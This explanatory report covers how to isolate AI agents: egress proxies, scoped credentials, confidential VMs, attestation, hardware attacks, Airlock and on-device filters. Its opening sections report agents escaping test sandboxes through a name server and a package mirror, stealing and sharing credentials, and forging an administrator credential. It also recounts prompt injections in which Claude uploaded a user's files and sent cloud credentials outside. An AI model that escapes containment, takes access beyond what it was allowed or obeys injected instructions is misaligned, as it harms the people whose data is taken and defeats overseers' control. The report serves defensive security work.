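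Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that an agent found another way out on 20 September, through its environment's name server. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. Because of a configuration error, the name server was forwarding lookups to the outside, and the agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This is the path through the name server in the coding assistant's graph. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, restricted lookups to approved domains and record types, and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

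Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI kept the connections its "offline" environment needed for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had teams of its own agents attack the environment, and almost every one of these services had flaws that gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network rules.

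A statement by OpenAI, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), sounds more reassuring. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without the monitors noticing. Both accounts can be true if the routes were difficult to use or the monitors would have noticed their use. In that case, containment during the tests depended on detection as well as on closed paths.

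Cutting every connection would make research harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who argued that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. He doubted that the added security would justify this for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer also explained that training depends on many resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

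Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed that the new network isolation works. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's planned repairs. In a separate pilot review, the two organisations found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

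EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach. On the same day in November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments.

### Testing for an indirect path

A firewall test that tries to open a website from the sandbox checks only for a direct connection. To find indirect ones, the company could proceed as follows:

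1. List every service the sandbox can contact, including easily forgotten ones such as the name server and the log collector. Take the connections from the actual firewall rules and cloud permissions, since a design document may be out of date.
2. Follow the arrows from each service and mark every path that ends at the internet or at another sandbox.
3. Set up an outside server that no legitimate program contacts. From a test sandbox, try to get each reachable service to connect to it. If anything arrives, there is a path, whatever the firewall reports.
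4. Assume that one service has already fallen. Run a test program on the mirror itself and record what it can reach, then do the same for the other services.
5. Leave a harmless marker through one sandbox and look for it from another.

OpenAI's own tests had similar aims. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), agents tried to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate between isolated sandboxes. Other tests started with an agent already outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host. This lets testers examine the outer layer of security even if they can't get through the inner one. Diario TI adds that the agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration details, so they did not have to work out how it was built.

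Any path the test finds exists, but the test may miss others. The result also goes out of date quickly. For example, someone may connect the log collector to a cloud service next week, which would add an arrow to the graph without any change to the sandbox. The company should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes a network rule or a shared service.

### An ordinary mistake or a new threat

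Some critics regard the incident as a conventional security failure. The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on using microVMs to protect hosts from agents two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Stack, the company strengthened its sandboxes but neglected a vulnerable connection across the perimeter.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a caching proxy because they could have asked people or other agents to place packages in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI had not made outgoing traffic impossible, for example with a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. A diode could bring packages in, but the sender would have to choose them in advance because no request could travel back through it.

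OpenAI acknowledges that its controls needed strengthening but puts more weight on what the models could do. It argues in its report that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) partly agree. They think standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that these models may need test environments with no outside connection.

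The critics are right that a shared service with internet access is a familiar risk, and the responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using the mirror to move through the network. Configuration errors also caused the September escape and another incident that OpenAI has described, in which an evaluation run by the testing company Irregular had internet access when it was meant to be offline.

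The speed of the second escape supports OpenAI's position. Its agents found a previously unknown flaw in a mirror that responders had just rebuilt, and used it within two days. With a less capable model, the same mistake might have gone unnoticed for years. Greater capability makes the mistake more serious, but the remedy is still Keirstead's proposal to remove the path, which works no matter how many unknown flaws an agent can find in the mirror.

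### How an egress proxy works

Some work requires a live connection. For example, the coding assistant might need to read a bug report on the site where the company keeps its code. An egress proxy can restrict what passes through it. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and network rules block all other outgoing traffic. OpenShell's supervisor includes such a proxy.

1. Name resolution. The sandbox gives the proxy the site's name, and the proxy looks up the address. The sandbox then needs no name server of its own, which removes the kind of path that the agent used in September. The proxy rejects names that lead to internal addresses, because it may be able to reach company servers that the sandbox cannot.
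2. Destination check. The proxy compares the name and port with its list, connects to the address it has just looked up, and verifies the site's certificate. If the site redirects the request to a different address, the proxy starts again from step 1.
3. Method check. The proxy decrypts the request to find out what it would do. A web request names a method, such as GET for reading or POST for sending data. The policy might allow GET for bug reports and refuse everything else.
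4. Credential substitution. The proxy replaces any credential that the sandbox supplied with the company's own.

The order matters, because a request that fails a check should never contain the real credential. Some sites repeat parts of a request in their responses, so the proxy should also remove the credential from anything it returns.

The method check can't stop every leak, because a request that only reads a page still sends a URL to the site, and that URL can contain a small amount of data. Restricting the paths and lengths of URLs reduces the amount, but even a short URL can hold a password. The company must therefore also consider who can read the requests that arrive at each approved site.

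### What an approved domain permits

Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could steal a user's files from Claude Cowork through a domain on its allowlist. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the egress proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's domain. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

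The files left the sandbox even though it worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to an allowlist permits every function reachable through that domain. If the coding assistant's company approves its code-hosting site so that agents can read bug reports, it may also be letting them publish a repository, post a comment or start an automated job on the site's computers.

Restricting the method might not have stopped the attack on Cowork, because Cowork also has to send data to Anthropic. The request was suspicious because of the account it used. Anthropic therefore added a proxy that only passes requests to its servers if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session. The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Such a fetch would add an arrow to the graph from the approved service to other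 sites.

Anthropic put this check in a new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers cannot tell which key belongs to a session. If an agent took over the guest's kernel, the proxy might not survive, but two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would, because Anthropic enforces them outside that kernel. A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could still compare the same token and would be harder for the agent to disable.

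### What one leaked credential exposes

Suppose the company runs 200 sandboxes for 50 projects, and each sandbox needs a credential to read its project's code. The company can give every sandbox the same credential or give each its own, and it can decide how long each credential stays valid.

| Credential | What one leak exposes | How long it stays useful | What stops if the company revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
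| Shared by all sandboxes, no expiry | 50 projects | until someone revokes it | all 200 sandboxes |
| One per sandbox, valid for a year | one project | up to a year | one sandbox |
| One per sandbox, valid for 15 minutes | one project | up to 15 minutes | one sandbox |

A shared credential also makes an investigation harder, because the logs show the same identity for every sandbox. Revoking it stops everyone's work, so the person on call has a reason to wait until they are certain.

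Narrowing a credential's scope limits what an agent can reach with it, while shortening its lifetime limits how long the agent can use it. If a credential expires after 15 minutes but opens all 50 projects, an agent that acts immediately can still reach them all. In the July incident, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first obtained confidential data from its servers. A 15-minute lifetime might have made those credentials useless to the other agents, but not to the one that first obtained them.

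Short-lived credentials also make the system that issues them a more valuable target. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to create a new administrator credential. As long as a stolen signing key remains valid, revoking individual credentials achieves little, because the thief can make more. A store of secrets carries a similar risk, because one breach can expose many credentials. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

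Separate credentials do not isolate users if the service lets them see each other's activity. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads by 6 July, but agents built a new message board on the rebuilt mirror two days later. According to Wijk and colleagues, the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to do this. To close that channel, OpenAI would have needed a mirror that hides each user's activity from the others, or a separate mirror for each run.

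Credentials are safest when they are kept out of the sandbox entirely. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's own defences had little basis for blocking it. Anthropic says only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the upload or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

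Cowork follows this principle by keeping the user's credentials in the host's password store and giving the virtual machine a restricted token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials. Similarly, the coding assistant's supervisor adds a password to an outgoing request, so the agent never receives the password and cannot steal it. The agent can still make any request that the supervisor approves during the session, so the password should permit no more than the task requires.

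## Confidential computing: protecting a workload from its own host

The coding assistant's supervisor keeps passwords out of the sandbox, but it has to hold them in its own memory. Whoever runs the host, such as a cloud provider, can read that memory.

Ordinary virtualisation protects the host from its guests and the guests from one another, but it does not protect a guest from the host, because the hypervisor can read and change the guest's memory and processor state. In a confidential VM, the hypervisor still starts the guest, gives it memory and decides when it runs, but the hardware stops the hypervisor from reading or secretly changing the guest's data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version assumes a hostile hypervisor as the worst case, whatever the provider's real intentions. AMD's version does not guarantee that the guest will keep running, since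 the host can always switch it off.

### Encrypted memory and page ownership

AMD calls its technology for confidential VMs SEV-SNP, Intel calls its version TDX, and Arm has a design called CCA.

In AMD's design, a security processor on the main chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine. It sends the key to the memory controller, the part of the chip that exchanges data with the memory modules, and never to the hypervisor. The controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back. Data inside the chip stays unencrypted because decrypting it at every use would be too slow. When a virtual machine pauses, the chip also encrypts that machine's processor state before the hypervisor takes over.

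Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from choosing which data the guest gets. A hostile hypervisor could save an encrypted page and put it back later, and the old contents would decrypt correctly. It might use this to restore an address that the company had removed from a list of approved addresses.

AMD therefore keeps a table with one entry for each 4 KB page of the host's memory. The entry records which guest owns the page, at which guest address it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks the entry when a guest uses one of its private pages and when the hypervisor tries to write to one. Suppose the guest's page 20 is stored in the host's page 730, and the hypervisor wants the guest to read page 731 instead:

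1. The hypervisor assigns page 731 to the guest as its page 20. The hardware marks the new entry as "not accepted", and only the guest can change that.
2. The hypervisor edits its page tables so that guest page 20 leads to host page 731.
3. The guest reads page 20. The processor finds the right owner and address but no acceptance, and raises an exception.
4. The guest accepted page 20 once before, so the exception means that the hypervisor has swapped the memory. The guest should stop. If it accepted the page again, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

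The table uses 16 bytes per page, or about 4 GB on a server with a terabyte of memory.

Arm's CCA stops the hypervisor from managing the page tables of confidential VMs. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that a small layer of trusted firmware manages them instead, while the host still supplies memory and schedules the guests. Intel's TDX also encrypts the guest's memory and detects replayed, corrupted or remapped pages.

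### Adding a GPU

AMD's processors also apply the ownership check to devices, so an ordinary disk or network card cannot read a guest's private memory. The guest copies outgoing data into memory it shares with the host, and has to encrypt anything sensitive first.

An inference server also has to protect the weights, prompts and answers that pass through its GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs join a virtual machine protected by TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces a signed report about itself. It releases the session keys only after both its report and the virtual machine's have passed verification. From then on, data and commands sent between the processor and GPU are encrypted, as is traffic between GPUs in the same server.

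The data still passes through shared memory. Intel and AMD have developed ways for an approved device to use a guest's private memory directly, but according to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA did not yet support them for its confidential GPUs.

### What it costs to run a model

Measured slowdowns range from about 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, and also tested NVIDIA's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 in Google's cloud and ran two models at a fixed request rate. Asad and Grunseid used eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs.

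| Measured by | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, no GPU | under 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, tuned software | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, software as shipped | 34–39% |

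Wang and colleagues report higher losses than the table, 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they divide the difference by the slower speed in confidential mode, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Their figures are useful for planning because they show how much capacity an operator would have to add to make up the loss. Users also waited 21.8 and 27.8 per cent longer for the first word.

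In the B200 tests, confidential computing didn't slow the GPU's calculations, but it increased the time to send the GPU a command from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7. One model, served with vLLM, needed about 185 commands for each step of output. That added 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or 2.27 milliseconds, to a step that normally takes 4.51 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them as a bundle. In an artificial test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

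Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduces its bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent, and bundling does not help with this. Tensor parallelism is affected most because the GPUs exchange data in every layer. An operator can reduce the loss by splitting a model over no more GPUs than it needs.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of technology, so their low figures deserve independent confirmation. They did not measure transfers between machines, so the overhead for a service with separate prefill and decode servers is unclear. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla, did not look for the cause of the slowdown they reported. Their advice to reserve 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity seems the safer starting point until an operator has tested its own software.

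### Attestation, step by step

A confidential VM looks like any other from outside, so a dishonest provider could charge for one and run an ordinary VM instead. Attestation gives the customer evidence of which kind is running. Suppose the company keeps the supervisor's passwords on a key server in its own office and wants to send them only to a genuine copy of the supervisor, running in a confidential VM on AMD hardware.

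1. **Measurement.** While the host loads the virtual machine, the security processor computes a running hash. For each page *i*, it combines the previous hash with the page's contents, address, type and permissions: dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ). Changing one byte, or loading the pages in a different order, changes the final value.
2. **Challenge.** The supervisor contacts the key server, which replies with a random number that it has never used before.
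3. **Report.** The supervisor creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the random number and asks the security processor for a report that includes this hash. The security processor adds the measurement, firmware versions and settings, and signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip.
4. **Comparison.** The key server checks the signature against AMD's certificates. It then compares the measurement with the value that the company calculated in advance, and checks the random number, the public key, the firmware version and whether debugging is off.
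5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the passwords with the supervisor's public key. Only the holder of the private key, which never leaves the confidential VM, can decrypt them.

The random number stops an attacker from presenting an old report. Including the public key stops another program from forwarding the supervisor's report and collecting the passwords itself.

To calculate the expected measurement, the company has to build the same software twice, byte for byte, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the measurement. The company can also sign the expected measurement and give it to the host before the launch. The security processor then refuses to start a virtual machine with any other measurement, whereas an ordinary report reveals the wrong software only once it is running.

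### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that genuine hardware loaded particular software, but not that the software is free of malicious code or flaws. If someone has hidden a back door in the supervisor, the report will still be valid, because it contains a correct measurement of the supervisor that was loaded.

The measurement also covers only the guest's state at launch. If an adversary takes over the guest's kernel an hour later, the measurement stays the same, so even a fresh report will look normal. Attestation is therefore more informative for the supervisor, which should run the same program all day, than for the sandbox, which constantly downloads packages and runs new code.

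The measurement doesn't cover files that the guest opens after starting, unless measured software checks them. The supervisor's policy may be such a file. The company can have the supervisor include a hash of the policy in the report's free field, together with the key and the random number, and withhold the passwords if the hash doesn't match the right policy.

### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

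Confidential VMs protect a workload only if nobody tampers with the running machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs under $1,000 and can record all memory traffic in a server with DDR5, a recent type of memory. The traffic is encrypted, but identical data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers used the resulting patterns to recover keys on Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, which also places a device between the processor and memory and uses it to make several addresses lead to the same piece of memory.

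A stolen attestation key does more damage than the theft of one guest's data, because its holder can sign convincing reports for a machine with no protection. TEE.fail also showed that extracted keys can be used to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads unprotected. An attacker could take the key from their own server, so guards at the provider's data centre would not protect a customer who accepts reports from any genuine chip. AMD's reports normally identify the chip, so a customer can accept only those from chips on the provider's list, but some providers use a different kind of signing key that leaves out the chip's identity.

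Another attack needed no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that flaws in AMD's EPYC Milan processors let software extract the secret from which the chip's attestation keys are derived. An attacker could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD had fixed. Asad and colleagues note that a patch has closed the first flaw in the chain.

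Intel and AMD do not plan to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. AMD's design does not promise to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and *TEE Anchor* explains that a fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware. AMD has made related attacks harder. Its newer chips can hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor, and its firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory. Neither measure is enough against someone with access to the memory bus. TEE.fail worked with the hiding feature switched on, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* mentions a cheap device that evades the start-up check.

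*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are much harder to attack in this way. But the company that guards the building usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust its physical security while distrusting its control of the software. Relying on the company's guards is reasonable if the customer fears a hacker or an administrator working remotely, but it is a much weaker defence against a provider that decides, or is ordered, to open the server.

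### Monitoring a guest that the host cannot read

The hardware protections block a safety team's access from the host as well as a spying operator's. A monitor that reads the guest's memory through the hypervisor, as Livewire did, gets only encrypted data from a confidential VM. A monitor that reads the host's memory from a DPU, like NVIDIA's Argus, should also fail on AMD systems, because the ownership check applies to devices too. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the tools that record a GPU's activity in detail, since they could leak protected data.

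The host can still observe when the guest runs, which memory pages it uses, and how much data it sends to which addresses. It can also terminate the guest or cut its network connection. An operator who suspects an agent in a confidential VM can therefore stop it, but has much less evidence for deciding whether to do so.

Moving the monitor to a gateway helps only if the company trusts the gateway's operator, because a classifier has to read prompts in plain text. If the provider must not see the prompts, the classifier must also run in a confidential VM. A probe inside the inference server keeps working because it already runs inside the protected environment.

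AMD's SEV-SNP also supports monitoring from inside the guest. It divides the guest into four privilege levels, and the page-ownership table stores separate permissions for each. A small monitor at the highest level can read the guest kernel's memory, but the kernel cannot read or change the monitor. This resembles the two trust levels in Windows, except that the customer does not have to trust the host's hypervisor. The launch measurement includes the monitor, so the customer can verify that it was loaded. A hostile kernel could still mislead the monitor with false records, as it could mislead Livewire.

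### Three places for the supervisor

Airlock puts the supervisor and the agent in separate confidential VMs. The table sets it beside the two more familiar arrangements.

| | Supervisor on the host | Supervisor and agent in one confidential VM | Each in its own confidential VM (Airlock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes over its guest's kernel | the supervisor survives unless the host's software has a flaw | the supervisor falls | the supervisor survives |
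| The operator tries to read the passwords | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Operator and agent cooperate | the supervisor falls | the supervisor falls | the supervisor survives |
| A monitor on the host reads the agent's memory | possible | blocked | blocked |

A company that buys confidential computing as a general improvement in security could end up with the arrangement in the middle column, which leaves the passwords accessible to the agent.

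The entries in the right-hand column hold only if the agent cannot break into the supervisor's virtual machine through the requests it sends. The trusted computing base, which Abdollahi and colleagues describe as small, includes a complete Linux kernel and the OpenShell supervisor. By Anderson's standard, that is far too much code to test completely. The design's real advantage is that the agent can reach only a narrow part of it.

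### Airlock's file and socket devices

The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network card of its own. It has one virtual device for files and one for sockets, and the supervisor's virtual machine operates both. When the test runner opens a project file:

1. The agent's kernel writes the request into a region of memory that only the two virtual machines can access.
2. It asks the trusted firmware to notify the supervisor's virtual machine. The host takes no part in this.
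3. A program there compares the path with the file policy. If the policy allows the access, the program opens the file on its own disk and puts the reply into the shared memory.

OpenShell normally restricts files with Landlock inside the sandbox, where an adversary who controls the kernel can remove the restriction. In Airlock, the supervisor's virtual machine controls whether the agent may open a file, and this check also applies to the agent's kernel. The supervisor's virtual machine does not receive every read and write, because the agent's kernel may cache files it has read and batch changes before sending them.

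Network requests travel through the socket device to the supervisor, which applies OpenShell's usual checks and adds the real password to approved requests.

Two ordinary confidential VMs joined by an encrypted link would not give the same protection, because a host working with the agent could attach a second network card to the agent's VM. Airlock's firmware removes all memory that the agent's VM shares with the host, so such a card would have nowhere to exchange data. Small leaks remain possible. For example, a cooperating agent and host could encode messages in the timing of the few operations the host still handles.

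### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, and compared Airlock with OpenShell in a single confidential VM. The increases with Airlock therefore reflect the overhead of separating the supervisor from the agent, which adds to the overhead of confidential computing itself.

| Average time per task | One confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
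| Waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Local system | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

The user notices only 7 per cent because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The 33 per cent figure is more relevant for an agent that mostly compiles code and runs tests. These times exclude Airlock's optional tamper-evident log, which adds a few seconds per task.

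Socket throughput fell by 51 to 70 per cent, to between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits a second. The test board's network port is limited to 2.5 gigabits a second, so this drop would not have slowed downloads from the internet. Short messages were slightly faster than before. Most file operations lost little speed, but throughput fell by 35 per cent when a program waited for each small change to reach the disk before continuing, as databases often do.

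There were so few runs that chance visibly affected the results. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4 per cent sooner with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Airlock's agent had two processor cores and 2 GB of memory, while the agent and supervisor in the comparison setup shared three cores and 3 GB. This difference may explain part of the slowdown. Nobody checked whether the agent's answers were correct.

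The board lacks Arm's confidential computing features and imitates them in software. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware, mainly because newer chips should handle interrupts from disks and network cards without involving the host. They list NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt among the platforms the design applies to. Porting Airlock to Intel or AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation, and AMD's design would be harder to adapt.

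Airlock also does nothing about an agent that misuses its permissions, for example by posting the company's source code on a site where it is allowed to post comments.

A company that rents servers today could still run the supervisor in a separate confidential VM and connect it to the sandbox over an encrypted link. A dishonest host could give the sandbox another way onto the internet, but neither the host nor the agent could simply read the passwords from the supervisor's memory.

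## Edge devices and users' own computers

Confidential computing protects a workload from the host's operator. On a phone, laptop or robot, the operator is whoever holds the device. Suppose the company gives its developers a version of the coding assistant that runs on their laptops with a small local model, so they can work on trains. A developer can switch the laptop off, copy or replace its files and, with administrator rights, install any software. The laptop may also be offline for days, during which the company cannot update the classifier, withdraw a permission or find out what the agent has done.

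When the laptop cannot reach the supervisor on the company's server, the company again has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it run unwatched. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent edit project files offline but block any action that needs a company password until the laptop reconnects.

### Owners who want the filter and owners who do not

A safety filter shipped with a local model typically consists of a small classifier and code that blocks a request or answer if the classifier's score is too high. How well the filter works depends mostly on whether the device's owner wants it.

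If the owner wants the filter, the adversary is someone else, such as a person who wrote a malicious app or planted text on a web page. The operating system can then protect the filter with the same measures that work on a server, including a separate account, read-only files and signed settings.

The owner of a device controls the operating system that is supposed to protect the filter. An owner who does not want the filter can delete it, raise its threshold so that it never triggers, or load the model's weights into another program without a filter. Encrypting the weights makes that last option harder but does not prevent it, because the device has to decrypt them to run the model. The vendor could train the model to refuse harmful requests, but an owner who has the weights can retrain it. A second filter on the same device does not help either, because the owner can remove that too. A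 filter on the device still stops accidents and casual misuse, but the vendor should not count on it to stop a determined owner.

The vendor has more control over anything the owner needs from a server, such as a larger model, because the server can refuse to work with a modified device if it can recognise one. Google's cloud service for phones, Private AI Compute, uses keys stored in the phone to check the phone's state and whether the app is genuine. The security company NCC Group reviewed the service for Google. In the review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) warn that a determined attacker who has the phone may be able to extract those keys, though they expect the gain not to be worth the effort.

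A company laptop is an intermediate case. The company owns it and can withhold administrator rights, but the developer takes it home.

### Secure boot, TrustZone and rollback protection

Secure boot makes a device start only software that the holder of a signing key has approved. The processor first runs a small program permanently stored in the chip at the factory. That program checks the digital signature of the boot loader, which checks the kernel before starting it. If the filter is part of the signed system, the device can also detect changes to the filter.

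Like attestation, these checks verify software only as it loads and don't protect it from later attacks. A flaw in the factory's program is permanent. In 2019 a researcher published one that affected iPhones up to the iPhone X, and Apple could not fix the phones it had already sold. Many laptops and some phones also let their owners turn secure boot off. This lets people run their own software, but it removes the protection against an owner who wants to disable the filter.

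Arm TrustZone gives the processor two modes. On a phone, the usual operating system and apps run in the normal mode, and a small separate operating system runs in the secure mode. The hardware marks each memory access with its mode and blocks normal-mode access to the secure mode's memory. An adversary who controls the phone's kernel therefore cannot directly read a key stored in that memory.

TrustZone is better suited to storing keys and checking fingerprints than to running a language-model filter. Manufacturers usually reserve little memory for the secure mode and decide which programs may run in it. Those programs typically share one operating system, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. If the main model runs in the normal mode, an adversary there can send the filter harmless text in place of the real text, or ignore the filter's result.

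Google is developing an alternative for Android that can hold larger programs. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes AISeal, a virtual machine on the phone meant to protect personal data even if an adversary takes over the main operating system. In the full design, an assistant could read and summarise the user's calendar inside the virtual machine, and only the summary would leave. Google has begun rolling out the protected storage. According to Elbalad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, Google has not set a date for running models and agents inside the virtual machine and is still working on giving them direct access to the phone's AI accelerator.

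If the model and its filter both ran in AISeal, an adversary in the main operating system could no longer intercept what passes between them. However, AISeal puts several services in one virtual machine to save memory and battery, so keeping a misbehaving agent away from the filter would depend on the access controls inside that virtual machine.

Rollback protection stops a device from running old software whose signature is still valid. Suppose version 2 of the filter has a flaw that version 3 fixes. An adversary could reinstall version 2, and secure boot would accept it. With rollback protection, the device stores the number of the lowest version it may run. It keeps this number where it can only go up, such as in a row of fuses in the chip. After the update to version 3, the device raises the number to 3 and refuses version 2.

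A laptop that stays offline never receives version 3, so it keeps running the flawed version. The stored number may also cover only the operating system, in which case the model and filter need their own numbers. If version 3 crashes, the owner cannot go back to the earlier version. Vendors can reduce that risk by raising the stored number only after the new version has run without trouble for a while.

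### A model split between device and cloud

When a model is too large for the device, its first layers can run there and the rest on a server. The device sends the server the activations from its last local layer instead of the text. This split also lets the vendor keep most of the weights private.

With the Llama model used earlier to compare splits, the device sends 8 KB per token (4,096 two-byte numbers). A 1,000-token prompt therefore comes to about 8 MB, roughly 2,000 times the size of the text, and takes more than three seconds to upload at 20 Mbit/s. Each new token also has to pass through the device's layers before the server can compute the next one. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model cannot generate more than 20 tokens a second, however fast the server is. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) combines splitting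 with a technique that guesses several tokens and has the large model check them together, so one round trip can yield more than one token.

Sending a server activations instead of text does little to keep a prompt private, because the activations contain almost everything in it. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) tested ten models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, keeping the first five layers on the device. A server with a copy of those layers could search for an input that produced the same activations. On average, it recovered between 92 and 99.9 per cent of a prompt's tokens, depending on the model, and did about as well on medical consultations as on general questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, recovering each prompt took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

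Distorting the activations gave only limited protection. In the smallest model, random noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruined the answers. Keeping more layers on the device helped somewhat. When Fan and Wang set half of the smallest model's activations to zero, prompt recovery on general questions fell from 98.9 per cent with two local layers to 69.8 per cent with seven. They also propose adding noise in the directions that most disrupt recovery, and report that it protects better than random noise with little loss of quality.

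*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* uses the secrecy of the local layers as a defence. The device keeps the first and last layers, along with any changes from further training, and the server never gets them. This defence could help a company that trains its own local layers and rents the server. It helps much less if the server's operator supplied the layers or if every customer's phone has the same ones.

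An attacker without the weights can also recover text by training a decoder on examples of tokens and the activations they produce. The same paper describes a test with about 1,100 examples and notes that a larger set would probably make the decoder more accurate. Recovery became harder at deeper layers, but *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) still gives examples of text recovered from the twentieth layer.

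The split also limits where a monitor can run. A classifier that reads the prompt can run on the device, but an owner who doesn't want it there can remove it. A probe can run on the server and score the activations as they pass through the remaining layers. The owner would find it harder to evade this probe than one that receives copies of activations, because if they sent activations from a harmless prompt, the server would answer that prompt. They might still construct activations that mislead the probe.

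If the server also runs the last layers, it produces the answer's text and can run an output classifier on it. If the device runs them, the server can inspect only activations. The probe on the server is then the safer choice for the vendor, but it conflicts with privacy. Noise that stops the server from recovering the prompt may also hide the evidence the probe needs.

### Attested cloud processing for phones

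Apple and Google also send complete requests to the cloud, and use attestation to show the phone which software will receive them. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a phone takes these steps with each request:

1. The phone asks a load balancer for servers. The load balancer returns a small selection without learning who is asking.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the attested measurement of its software with a public log. Apple can add releases to this log but cannot remove one without detection.
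3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. The load balancer cannot.
4. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user.

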